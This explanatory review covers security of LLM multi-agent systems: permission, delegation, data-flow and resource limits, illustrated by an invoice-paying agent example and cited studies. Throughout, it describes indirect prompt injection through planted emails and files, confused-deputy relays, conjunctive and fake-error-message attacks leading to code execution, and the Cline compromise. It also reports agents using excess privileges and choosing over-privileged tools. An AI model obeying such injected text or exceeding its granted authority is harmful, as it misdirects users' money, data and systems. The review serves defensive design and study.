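# How permission limits, resource limits and other design constraints affect the security of LLM multi-agent systems

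## Multi-agent systems, the attacks on them, and what counts as a design-level constraint

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software lets its output set off actions. The model writes a request, such as to search a mailbox, the software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. This repeats until the task is complete. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an agent in these terms, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) describes it more briefly as a model that calls tools in a loop. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a bank's payment interface.

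A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect one another. Builders divide work among agents so that each can specialise. Often one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task and assigns the parts to the others. Builders can restrict which tools each agent holds, what authority it may hand on, which agents may exchange messages and how much computation each may use. How much these restrictions make the system harder to attack is an empirical question, and the answers depend a good deal on how one defines an attack, a restriction and a success.

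### A small example

Suppose a company uses three agents to pay its invoices. The mail agent can only search and read the company's inbox. The payments agent can send money from the company's account. The orchestrator can only exchange messages with the other two agents and has no direct access to the inbox or the account. An employee asks the orchestrator to pay the supplier invoices that arrived this week. It asks the mail agent to find them, gets back a list of names, amounts and account numbers, and sends that list to the payments agent, which makes the transfers.

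An agent's permissions are the actions the software allows it to take, and its assigned scope is the task someone gave it. For example, a payments agent might have permission to pay anyone but be assigned only a few invoices. The software would then allow it to transfer money to a stranger's account, even though that transfer is outside its scope.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber-security agencies, describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the workflow gains all of the agent's access and can approve payments. This makes the agent a "confused deputy", a trusted component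 that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The audit logs look normal because every action ran under the agent's own identity.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, requires such a system to have at least two participants that others can address separately and whose outputs can affect one another, through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated actions. The number of models does not matter, so the three invoice agents qualify even if they all run on the same model. A pipeline in which one participant plans, criticises and checks its own work does not qualify.

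### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through one channel. The employee's request, the system prompt (standing text that the designer places ahead of every conversation) and the body of an email all reach the model as text. Injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types instructions that compete with the designer's. It is indirect when a third party plants the text in something the agent will read while working, and the user is then often the victim. In an example from NIST, a model inside an email client reads a malicious message and forwards private mail to the attacker, or spreads the message like a worm by sending it to everyone in the address book. An email that looks like an invoice is the obvious way to attack the invoice system.

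Banning every instruction that arrives from outside would stop this, but it would also stop a lot of useful work. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation changes an agent's behaviour by design. They also describe an agent asked to summarise one entry in a software project's issue tracker. It finds that the entry depends on a second one and reads that too, as the user would have wanted. In both cases, outside text changes what the agent does, just as in an attack. An attack differs in where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor information about where text came from.

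### Where an attacker can stand

Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions.

| Position | What the attacker controls | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the system (A1) | Content or services outside the system | A stranger who writes to the inbox |
| User (A2) | An authorised user's interface | An employee who types requests to the orchestrator |
| Member agent (A3) | One or more of the participating agents | Someone who controls the mail agent's replies |
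| Shared infrastructure (A4) | The coordinator, router, shared memory or monitoring | Someone who can rewrite messages between the agents |

An attacker's capabilities depend on more than its position in the system. Two attackers may each control a member agent, but only one may be able to write to shared memory or delegate tasks. A claim about a defence therefore needs to specify both the attacker's position and its capabilities. For example, removing a tool from the mail agent may greatly help against a malicious email from a stranger, but it gives no protection against someone who can rewrite the orchestrator's messages to the payments agent.

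### What interaction contributes to a failure

A failure in a multi-agent system may have nothing to do with the interaction between its agents. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play.

Interaction between agents makes little difference to an inherited failure. For example, an email assistant that forwards private messages to an attacker would fail the same way if it worked alone.

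Interaction amplifies a failure that could happen anyway when it changes the failure's likelihood, reach, persistence, privilege or impact. On its own, the mail agent can at worst return a false report of the inbox. Once the orchestrator passes that report on, the planted text has a route to the company's money. Yang and colleagues describe the same kind of route in published work on "control-flow hijacking", where outside content enters a system and trusted agents relay it to an agent that can run code or send email. Each step can look valid by itself. They also cite NetSafe, which studies how the pattern of connections among agents affects how far an attack travels.

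Harm can come from a combination of actions that the system authorised individually. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists this as a basic property of attacks on agents, and *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tests it directly. In the test, a coordinating agent split each user request into segments and sent them to other agents, one of which carried a hidden template that the attacker had altered. The attacker also placed a trigger phrase in the request. Neither part looked malicious by itself. The researchers ran the system with neither part, with each part alone and with both, on three small open models and three communication layouts. With both parts present, the attack succeeded in 23 to 33 percent of runs on average, depending on the model, and in 60 to 65 percent after the researchers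 optimised where the parts were placed. With neither part, it never succeeded. Most of the evidence points to the combination as the cause, but the separation is less clean than the paper's summary suggests, because the template alone had success rates of 40 and 50 percent in some individual configurations.

The remaining role covers failures that by definition require multiple agents, because the attack targets a relation between them. The main example is collusion. If the company required two agents to approve each large payment independently, secret coordination between them would destroy that independence. Vote manipulation is another example. Classical results on fault-tolerant computing guarantee correct agreement only when fewer than a third of the members are faulty, so the guarantee no longer holds if three agents in a group of seven are malicious.

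Telling these roles apart requires a comparison. For the invoice system, an experimenter could give a single agent both the inbox and the payment tool, send it the same malicious emails, and count the stolen payments. If the count stayed about the same, the failure would be inherited relative to that design. If it fell sharply, dividing the work among agents would have made the system less secure. If it rose, the division would have helped, and Yang and colleagues caution that interaction does not always reduce security. Collusion has no single-agent version, so the experimenter has to keep the group and change the relation between its agents, for instance by cutting a communication link.

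### Design-level constraints and model-level defences

A design-level constraint is a restriction that the system around the model places on tools, permissions, delegation, communication, data flow or resources. A model-level defence relies on the model's own behaviour, which developers shape through training or prompting. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) similarly distinguishes prompt-level defences, which leave the security decision to the model, from architectural defences, which move it outside the model.

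Papers label the levels of defence differently, so "system-level" does not cover the same defences in all of them. *RATION* (2026), a proposal for access control, uses "model-level" only for further training that makes a model more resistant to injection, and "system-level" for mechanisms around the agent. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) has a similar division, with sandboxing, permission control, limits on information flow and external monitoring on the system side. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences, classes some training methods as "system-level" because they constrain what the agent may do. Christodorescu and colleagues add a user level for human approvals and audits.

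A more reliable test is whether the restriction would still hold if the attacker already controlled everything the model writes. NIST recommends that designers assume much the same, because current defences against injection do not offer full protection. Three cases show how the test works.

A rule in the system prompt, such as "never pay an account that is not on the supplier list", is a model-level defence because it works only if the model complies, even though the designer wrote it and the attacker cannot delete it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested rules of this sort in a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, running on models from 2024. Despite the rules, the attacks caused four of the six agents to each take at least one action outside their scope.

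Removing a tool from an agent is a design-level constraint if the software refuses the agent's calls to it. If the mail agent's credentials do not work on the payment interface, no text can make that agent send a payment, even if an attacker fully controls it. Leaving the tool out of the prompt while the interface still accepts requests is only a model-level defence. Paul and Nandy enforced each agent's tool list at a gateway that handled all tool requests, and this stopped every attempt in their tests to use a tool beyond the agent's role. With that constraint alone, attacks carried by messages between agents still succeeded 31 percent of the time, the same rate as without it, because limiting the tools an agent can use directly does not limit what it can tell other agents.

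A second model that must approve each payment is hard to classify. The approval requirement is a design-level constraint, because the payments agent cannot skip it, but the decision comes from a model that the attacker's text may also reach. A reference monitor is software that checks every action against a policy before the action runs, and security engineers normally expect it to behave the same way every time. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a monitor correctly refuses unauthorised access 99 percent of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining one percent. NIST adds that model-based detectors can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. Model approval is best understood as a design-level constraint that relies on a model's judgement, so the protection it gives depends on how reliably that model decides.

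Five groups of design-level constraint have received enough study to examine in turn:

- Limits on tools and permissions set what each agent can do directly. The usual aim is least privilege, the rule that a component holds only the permissions its current task needs.
- Limits on delegation set what authority one agent may pass to another. Under capability attenuation, authority may shrink along the chain but never grow, so the orchestrator could let the payments agent pay three named suppliers and no one else.
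- Limits on data flow set what untrusted content may influence. A designer might let an email supply an amount but never a new account number.
- Limits on roles and communication set which agents exist, what each one sees and who may send messages to whom. In the invoice system, the mail agent cannot write to the payments agent directly.
- Limits on resources cap tokens (the units of text that a model processes), calls, time or money.

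Changes to a real system's design seldom affect only one of these dimensions. Splitting one agent into three, for example, changes the tools each agent has, the messages the agents exchange and the memory they share. Yang and colleagues ask researchers to vary one dimension at a time when possible, and otherwise to report which dimensions changed together.

### Attack success rate

Experiments usually express security as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal. This definition does not specify what counts as an attempt or as the goal. If an attacker sends 100 malicious emails to the invoice system, the mail agent might repeat the planted instruction in 40 cases, the orchestrator might turn it into a payment order in 15, and the money might leave the account in 5. The attack success rate is then 40, 15 or 5 percent, depending on which event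 counts as success. Yang and colleagues found this measure in 13 of the 44 evaluations they audited and conclude that 60 percent in one benchmark may describe a different event from 60 percent in another. A single end-to-end rate also does not show how far an attack got before something stopped it.

The number of tries matters as much. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce output its developer has forbidden, but its arithmetic also applies to injection. It re-examines a published comparison in which one method scored 89 percent and another scored 31 percent on the same model. The first method drew 392 responses to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the second drew a single response. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success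 in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98 percent when p is one percent and K is 392. The paper also tests plain forbidden requests with no jailbreak. Sampling 50 responses to each at a very random setting gave a success rate of 83 percent. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88 percent on that model, under a slightly different judge.

The judge is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, and its errors affect the measured success rate. If the true rate is a, and the judge counts a share t of real successes and a share f of failures as successes, the expected measured rate is t·a + f·(1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50 percent, with a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems, the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent. Measured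 rates can differ far more in practice. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 96.0 percent for attacks written in less common languages when the judge looked for keywords, and 2.7 percent when the judge was another model with detailed scoring instructions.

The attack success rate also depends on the attacker's settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on an attack method with three interchangeable templates. Against one model, the best template succeeded on 69 percent of requests, and the three together succeeded on 88 percent.

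How a study defines a successful attack matters especially in multi-agent work. Arif and colleagues counted an attack as successful when a marker string appeared in the compromised agent's output. They report that tool restrictions did not reliably stop the attack. This is weaker evidence against such restrictions than it sounds, because limiting an agent's tools does not by itself prevent it from writing a string.

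Rates from different studies therefore cannot be ranked against each other. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, provided the attacks, the number of tries and the judge stay fixed while the defence changes, but they still depend on the details of the method. Paul and Nandy report that the attack success rate fell from 31.2 to 4.2 percent after they added four defences around their six agents. For each type of attack they tried three models and kept the highest rate, so neither number describes any one model. The rates they give for the four categories of attack under the full set of defences average about 3.2 percent when weighted by the number of attack types, which does not match the 4.2. They had also revised failed attack texts until more of them got past the system-prompt rules, then tested the new defences with a fixed set of texts, which favours the new defences. It is credible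 that the defences lowered the rate, but an attacker who adapted to them would probably succeed more than 4.2 percent of the time, as Paul and Nandy acknowledge.

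## Limiting the tools and permissions of each agent

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege for computer systems in 1975. Under this principle, an agent holds only the permissions its task needs, which limits what an attacker can do even after taking over the agent.

### Five levels of restriction

For an ordinary program, least privilege usually comes down to one list of permissions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, apply it to agents at five levels:

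- The tool inventory is the set of tools an agent can see. The mail agent gets tools to search and read the inbox, and none to send mail or money.
- At the level of the invocation, the software checks whether the current step needs the tool. The payments agent has a transfer tool, but the software refuses calls to it until a list of invoices has arrived, and again after the last payment.
- At the level of the argument, the software checks what the call contains. A transfer goes through only if the recipient is a known supplier and the amount matches the invoice.
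- At the level of the data, the software limits how much of a tool's output goes back to the model. A search could return the sender, amount and account number of each invoice and leave out the rest of the mailbox.
- At the level of delegation, a sub-agent receives no more authority than its part of the task requires. An orchestrator with three invoices to pay would not pass on the authority to pay anyone at all.

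These restrictions stop different attacks. Suppose a stranger sends a false invoice with his own account number on it. Only a check on the recipient blocks the payment. Reducing the number of tools does not help, because the payments agent needs its transfer tool for real invoices. Checking when the tool is called does not help either, because the false payment comes at the step where payments are expected. Surapani and colleagues criticise "inventory-only restriction" because it reduces the number of tools but leaves each one with broad powers. Limiting the data each agent receives prevents leaks, because an agent cannot leak messages it never received.

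Some attacks work even when an agent has only the permissions it needs. For example, an agent that needs permission to write diagnoses can use the same permission to write a wrong one. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) describes a medical system in which agents write reports. A redesign that isolated the agents' functions and added several other controls reduced the success of two kinds of attack on every model tested, but attacks that changed diagnoses through the data fields worked as well as before.

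### Why it is hard to know what an agent needs

The developer of a phone app knows what the app does, so she can choose its permissions from a fixed list, and a reviewer can check them against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such developer and no fixed code, only a request in ordinary language. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, to say that the work is done. Nobody could have written the right policy before the request came in. It lets the agent open that one issue and write in the comment box, and do nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session.

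A follow-up request makes it harder to set permissions securely. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose its write access. The system could clear the agent's memory and derive a new policy, which is secure but discards useful context. Otherwise, it has to derive the policy while the agent's context contains text from the issue page, some of which an attacker may have written.

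The methods companies use to manage employees' permissions fit agents badly. The most common method is to attach permissions to roles. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a "support assistant", whose proper permissions vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. Because the role stays the same, it has to include every permission that any ticket might require. A finer method decides each request from its attributes, such as its purpose and the source of the data, but this works only if something reliable supplies the attributes. If the agent reports the purpose of a payment, the check relies on information from the component it is supposed to control.

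The remaining option is to ask the user for approval. If the user gives it at the start, nobody yet knows which calls the agent will make. Approving each call takes a lot of attention, and Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that users who cannot practically check a stream of technical calls switch on automatic approval.

### Permissions fixed before the task

When a designer does know the task, a fixed limit is simple and very reliable against the actions it rules out. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tests this by using seL4, an operating-system kernel (the innermost layer of software on a computer), to confine an agent to a compartment that can reach only the functions its task needs. The test uses AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while text planted in the tools' output tries to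 redirect them. Over 37 tasks and 249 attack cases, the fooled model tried 2,095 calls to functions outside its compartment, and the kernel refused every one. This is strong evidence that the enforcement works, but it is less informative about the invoice problem, where the harmful call goes to a function the task needs.

A fixed limit on arguments covers that case, but it also blocks legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts a gateway with a strict list of permitted payments between the agent and its tools, and tests it on 20 pairs of AgentDojo banking tasks and attacks. On both 2026 models in the test, the attack never succeeded, even without the gateway. The models did make some calls that the attacker wanted, and the gateway stopped seven of them. When there was no attack, the gateway lowered the share of tasks completed from 100 to 80 percent on both models, because its list blocked a legitimate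 first payment to a new recipient. In this test, the harm to legitimate work outweighed the security benefit. Twenty pairs and a single well-known attack are too few to show that the models would resist other attacks.

Such a list could work for a company with a stable set of suppliers. A company that pays new contractors every week would have to either add names constantly or let someone override the list, and regular overrides would remove most of the protection.

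### Permissions that narrow during the task

Several systems try to avoid this trade-off by adjusting permissions as the task proceeds. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) places a layer of software between the model and its tools. The layer sorts the tools into low-risk ones, which only read, and high-risk ones, which change something. At each step the agent proposes some calls. If all of them are low-risk, the agent may use any low-risk tool. If all are high-risk, it may use only the tools it proposed. If the proposal mixes the two, the layer postpones the high-risk calls to a later step. A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call after reading a short summary of the task so far.

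Betser and colleagues compared this with an unrestricted agent and with AgentDojo's tool filter, which picks tools once, at the start of the task. All three ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, over 97 tasks and 629 attack cases.

| | No restriction | Tools chosen once | Tools narrowed at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, all tasks | 24.3% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Attack success, banking | 36.5% | 11.4% | 0.9% |
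| Attack success, Slack (messaging) | 56.4% | 4.0% | 12.7% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 71.1% | 62.8% | 77.1% |
| Tasks completed, under attack | 60.4% | 56.9% | 69.2% |

Narrowing at each step gave the best overall result, and the agent completed more tasks than it did with no restriction. The summary is the likely cause, since I would not expect a restriction alone to have that effect. GPT-4o tended to call the same tool repeatedly, and the summary shows what it has already done. When the researchers removed the summary, the share of completed tasks dropped significantly.

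In the Slack tests, however, choosing tools once did better than AgenTRIM, probably because it took the browsing tool away from tasks that didn't need it. Most of the attacks that still worked against AgenTRIM told the agent to visit a particular web page. AgenTRIM counts visiting a page as reading, so it left the tool available, and this attack succeeded in about half of its attempts. An organisation can relabel a reading tool as high-risk, which would make sense for a tool that reads medical records, but labelling every tool high-risk made the agent fail many more ordinary tasks.

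AgenTRIM also relies on a model's judgement more than the name of its method, least-privilege tool access, suggests. If planted text leads the agent to propose a single transfer, the rule for high-risk tools makes just the transfer tool available. Only the second model can then stop the payment. That model's summary draws partly on tool output, which an attacker can influence, and AgentDojo's standard attacks do not target the summary. The extra layer made tasks take about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much.

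*Progent* (2025) expresses permissions as rules over tool names and arguments, and software checks every call against them. Betser and colleagues report an attack success rate on AgentDojo of 39.9 percent without Progent and a lower rate with it. Progent's own test uses a slightly changed version of the benchmark, because the original scoring counts one Slack attack as successful if the attacker's call appears in the log, even when the software blocked it. Progent's effect on ordinary work is less clear. Betser and colleagues report that agents complete noticeably fewer tasks with Progent than with AgenTRIM, but they took the Progent results from other papers and could not reproduce the system.

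The most precise of these designs is PAuth, from Sharma and colleagues. It addresses a limitation of OAuth, the standard that lets a website grant an app access to a user's account. An OAuth permission covers a kind of action, such as making transfers. If a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the bank can grant or refuse the agent permission to make transfers, but it isn't told the amount or recipient the user specified.

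PAuth sends the user's request to every service involved. Each service uses its own language model to translate the request once into a short program, which ordinary software turns into rules for the calls the service should expect. Suppose the request is to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account. Chase expects one transfer to Citi, equal to the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter it before it reaches Chase. If the balance is $400, a payment of $100 to Citi goes through. A payment of $101, or of $100 to someone else, triggers a question to the user.

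Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo. They also tested it on 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using an unneeded tool or skipping a condition, and PAuth stopped them all. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question to the user. The other 29 left details unspecified, for example by telling the agent to follow the instructions in a file. After the researchers rewrote those requests to include every detail, all 100 tasks ran without interruption.

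The perfect score depends on correct translations, which two of the researchers checked by hand. The 634 calls therefore tested only whether software can compare a call with a correct rule. Nobody tried to corrupt the translation, though Surapani and colleagues note that a manipulated request could produce a broader permission than the user intended. A "stopped" call also led to a question for the user, so a user who approves everything would still let it through. The invoice task is difficult for PAuth because "Pay the supplier invoices that arrived this week" leaves the amounts and accounts to the emails, so it resembles the 29 requests that led to questions. The employee would have to read the invoices and confirm the payments, which is safer but removes much of the reason for having the agents.

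These success rates measure different things, since PAuth's test counts single calls while the other two count whole attacks. Surapani and colleagues want evaluations of least privilege to report wrongly refused requests, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Of the three, AgenTRIM has the most complete published results on these measures, and PAuth gives the clearest account of the burden users would face.

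### Leaving the choice to the model

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) observes that most research on least privilege for agents enforces it outside the model. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the much simpler approach of giving an agent broad permissions and trusting it to use them sparingly works poorly.

In the first, *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (March 2026), Zhang, Fu and colleagues connected agents to ten real tool servers, with 122 tools for tasks such as managing cloud infrastructure, databases, email and files. They generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones, each with a plausible reason attached. They injected five randomly chosen malicious requests into each ordinary one, which gave 500 attack cases per model and setting. They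 tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.

Agents that chose each tool after seeing the previous result carried out the attack in 90.55 percent of cases on average, compared with 79.05 percent for agents that wrote a full plan first. Planning lowered the rate by about 20 percentage points for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash and by 9 for Qwen3-Max, but the rate rose slightly for DeepSeek-V3. The models often asked for confirmation before an action that would do irreversible damage, and they were easiest to fool with milder attacks, such as changing the status of unfinished work.

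So these models had some sense of which privileges were dangerous, and in most cases used them for the attacker anyway. The study tested no defences, so it does not show how far the rates would have fallen with narrower permissions. The result for planning is suggestive, though. The plan only guided the agent, and I would expect a larger effect if software had refused every call outside it, making the plan a design-level constraint. The zero in *aiAuthZ* came from different models, tasks and attacks, and neither result is a good estimate of how a current model behaves in general.

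Models also use more privilege than they need even when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., June 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could complete it. The low-privilege tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to privilege, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns per task. A choice counted as over-privileged if the agent picked a tool when one it hadn't tried had lower privilege and could also complete the task.

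Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 percent of tasks. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9 percent, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. Tool failures made the behavior much more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in 5 tasks, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The definition is strict here, since a person who had seen two tools fail might also use the administrator's version before trying a third. But real agents often encounter failed connections, and an attacker who can cause them may be able to push an agent towards its more powerful tools, though the study did not test this.

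Yang, Bu and colleagues then tried three ways to reduce over-privileged choices. General safety training taught two small models to refuse harmful requests but did not reliably reduce the rate of over-privileged choices, which fell from 68.8 to 62.5 percent in one model and rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent in the other. Instructions in the system prompt to prefer low privilege and to retry before escalating reduced the rate, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail. Further training specifically on choosing low privilege worked best, lowering the rate to 27.0 percent in Qwen3-8B and 18.9 percent in a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, with little loss of performance on general tests.

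That is a real improvement, and the software around a model that chooses well will refuse fewer of its requests. But the small model still chooses a tool with more privilege than the task needs in about a quarter of tasks, even with no attacker present. Making the high-privilege tool unavailable reduces that rate to zero.

### Testing whether an agent needs a permission

One way to find out which tools an agent doesn't need is to take a permission away and see whether the task still succeeds. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to coding agents, which read instruction files stored alongside a project's code. These files normally explain how to build and test the project, but an attacker can add a line that tells the agent to upload the user's files before it starts work.

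Aletheia uses a language model to translate an instruction file into a list of the permissions it requests. An instruction to upload an archive, for instance, becomes three permissions: to read the archive, to run the transfer program and to connect to the destination. Aletheia runs the coding task in a sandbox with all the permissions, then runs it again from the same starting point with one of them removed, and repeats this for each permission. The instruction file stays the same throughout. A permission p counts as unnecessary when three conditions hold:

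- the result of the full run passes the project's tests
- the result of the run without p passes the same tests
- the run without p really had less access, A(C₋ₚ) ⊊ A(C), where A(C) is everything the full configuration allows and A(C₋ₚ) is everything allowed without p

The third condition matters because permissions overlap. Removing an agent's permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent is still allowed to read the whole folder.

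Aletheia flags a file if it requests any unnecessary permission. It flagged all 314 malicious files in the test and 3 of the 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took an average of 44 seconds and cost an average of $0.22. All of these results come from one model and one small task, renaming a function in a Python program. The task needs almost no access, so any extra request stands out. For example, a file that requests permission to publish a package would look suspicious here but be reasonable when the task is to release software. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a flag shows that a file requested more access than the tested task needed, but does not establish bad intent.

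The method also does not produce a minimal set of permissions. If an agent has two editing tools, it can work without either one, so the method marks both as unnecessary even though the agent needs one of them. A failed run is weak evidence that a permission is necessary, because the agent may have failed for some other reason. Aletheia is best suited to checking permissions before deployment, on tasks that resemble the agent's real work.

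### What a narrower credential would have changed at Cline

Excess permissions have contributed to real attacks, usually alongside other faults. Christodorescu and colleagues reviewed eleven attacks on agent products and found that four involved violations of least privilege. These four attacks involved Microsoft Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, and in all of them information also flowed where it should not have.

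The 2026 compromise of Cline, an AI coding tool, shows the danger of giving an agent too much access. Cline used an agent to sort incoming issue reports, which involved reading text from strangers. It did not properly separate the agent from the credentials of the release pipeline, the automated process that publishes new versions of the software. Hardly any task requires an agent both to read text from strangers and to put code on users' machines.

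A credential that covered only reading and labelling issues would have stopped the sorting agent from publishing anything on its own authority. A malicious report could still have made the agent mislabel issues or write misleading comments. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) states more generally that credentials with a limited scope mainly reduce the authority that leaks through an agent's tools, and that prompt injection needs a separate defence. Narrow credentials also take work to issue and manage, and they can hinder a task that turns out to need more access than expected.

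The narrower credential would not have been enough if the agent could change something that the release pipeline later used, such as a stored build file. The pipeline would then have acted as a confused deputy, publishing the attacker's code with its own valid credentials, and a review of the sorting agent's permissions would have found nothing wrong. Blocking that route requires separate storage for the agent and the pipeline. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) therefore argues that reviews should cover what an agent can reach through other agents, which means reviewing two agents' permissions together whenever one can write what the other reads or the two can exchange messages.

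## Why limits on single agents can fail when agents pass requests to each other

The mail agent in the invoice system cannot pay anyone, but its report can lead the orchestrator to ask the payments agent for a transfer. A planted email that changes the report can therefore cause a transfer of the company's money even though every agent stays within its permissions.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described this kind of failure in 1988 and named it the confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) recounts his example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory, which also held the billing file. Users could not write to that directory, but they could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. When a user gave the billing file as the destination, the compiler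 overwrote it.

*Proof-of-Continuity* turns this into a definition. Let Priv(X) be the set of everything X may do, written as pairs of an object o and a right r over it. A confused deputy occurs when there is a user U and a deputy D such that:

- U lacks the right, (o, r) ∉ Priv(U)
- D has the right, (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)
- U sends D a request
- D exercises the right as a consequence of that request

In the invoice system, U is the stranger who sends the email, D is the payments agent, and the right is to transfer money from the company's account. The third condition applies only loosely, because the stranger never contacts the payments agent. His request passes through two other agents and arrives as an ordinary instruction from the orchestrator. The orchestrator is entitled to give such instructions, so checking who sent this one would find nothing wrong. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes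 this as a situation in which the agent is authorized but the use is not intended.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the person who lacks the right is the logged-in user. Its example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary, when the agent can read the personnel database and the employee can't. The remedy there is for the agent to act with the employee's permissions instead of its own. This doesn't work against a planted email, because the employee who asked for the invoices to be paid is allowed to make payments.

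Surapani and colleagues describe a similar attack that starts with an email. A user asks an orchestrator only to summarise some invoices, but one of the emails contains a payment request. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without telling it that the task is read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can identify the caller but can't detect that an email prompted the call. Passing on the read-only restriction would have stopped this attack. It wouldn't be enough in the earlier invoice system, where the user did ask for payments, so the restriction would have to specify who could be paid.

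### The premises and the remedies

The argument that limits on single agents can fail depends on five premises. If all five hold, an attacker can cause an action that the agent reading the attacker's text has no permission to take. Each remedy makes one of the premises false.

| Premise | Remedy that denies it | What could still go wrong in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can place text where an agent will read it. | Filter incoming content. | Invoices come from outside, and a filter can miss a false one. |
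| The agent's report carries the attacker's instruction or false information to the orchestrator. | Restrict reports to fixed fields, such as name, amount and account number. | A false account number fits the field. |
| The report changes what the orchestrator asks other agents to do. | Fix the plan before any agent reads outside text. | The plan includes payments, and the emails still supply their details. |
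| The orchestrator can call an agent with permission to do what the attacker wants. | Remove the permission, or the connection to that agent. | The system can no longer pay invoices by itself. |
| That agent acts without checking that the request is within what the user authorised. | Pass on limited authority with each request, and have software check it. | Someone has to state the limits correctly. |

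*DelegateGuard* (2026), a proposal for limiting delegated authority, identifies the last of these premises as the root cause. A subtask inherits more authority than it needs and keeps it for too long. But the attack needs all five premises, so calling one the root cause is a judgement about which is best to remove. There is a good case for removing the last one, because filters will miss some attacks, while software can check every payment against a list of approved recipients, although getting that list right is hard.

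Current agents do little of this checking by themselves. According to Chu, sub-agents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without independently verifying them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this partly to training, since developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt.

In Paul and Nandy's test of six agents, limiting each agent's tools cut the success rate of attacks that manipulate the orchestrator from 28 to 16 percent, presumably because the agents that the orchestrator then called had fewer tools to misuse. The limit did not affect attacks carried by messages between agents, but signing each message and recording where it came from cut their success rate from 31 to 2.8 percent. That effect is surprisingly large, because a signature shows which agent sent a message but not whether an attacker influenced its content.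 If a planted email deceives the mail agent, the agent will put a valid signature on its false report.

### False status reports

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, by Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), was an early demonstration of the whole chain. They tested three open-source toolkits for building multi-agent systems (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT). A typical system in the tests had an orchestrator, agents that read files and web pages, an agent that wrote code and another that ran it. The user made a harmless request, such as to show a file's contents.

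The attack relies on the difference between the content an agent returns and its report on how the task went. The attacker's file or web page contains text that imitates an error message and makes the content appear unavailable until someone takes a further step. The reading agent passes this on as the status of its task. Orchestrators need to adapt when a step fails, so the orchestrator looks for an agent that can take the further step and asks the code-running agent, which then runs the attacker's program. Triedman and colleagues distinguish this from indirect prompt injection because it targets the coordination between agents, although it also fits the broader definition of prompt injection.

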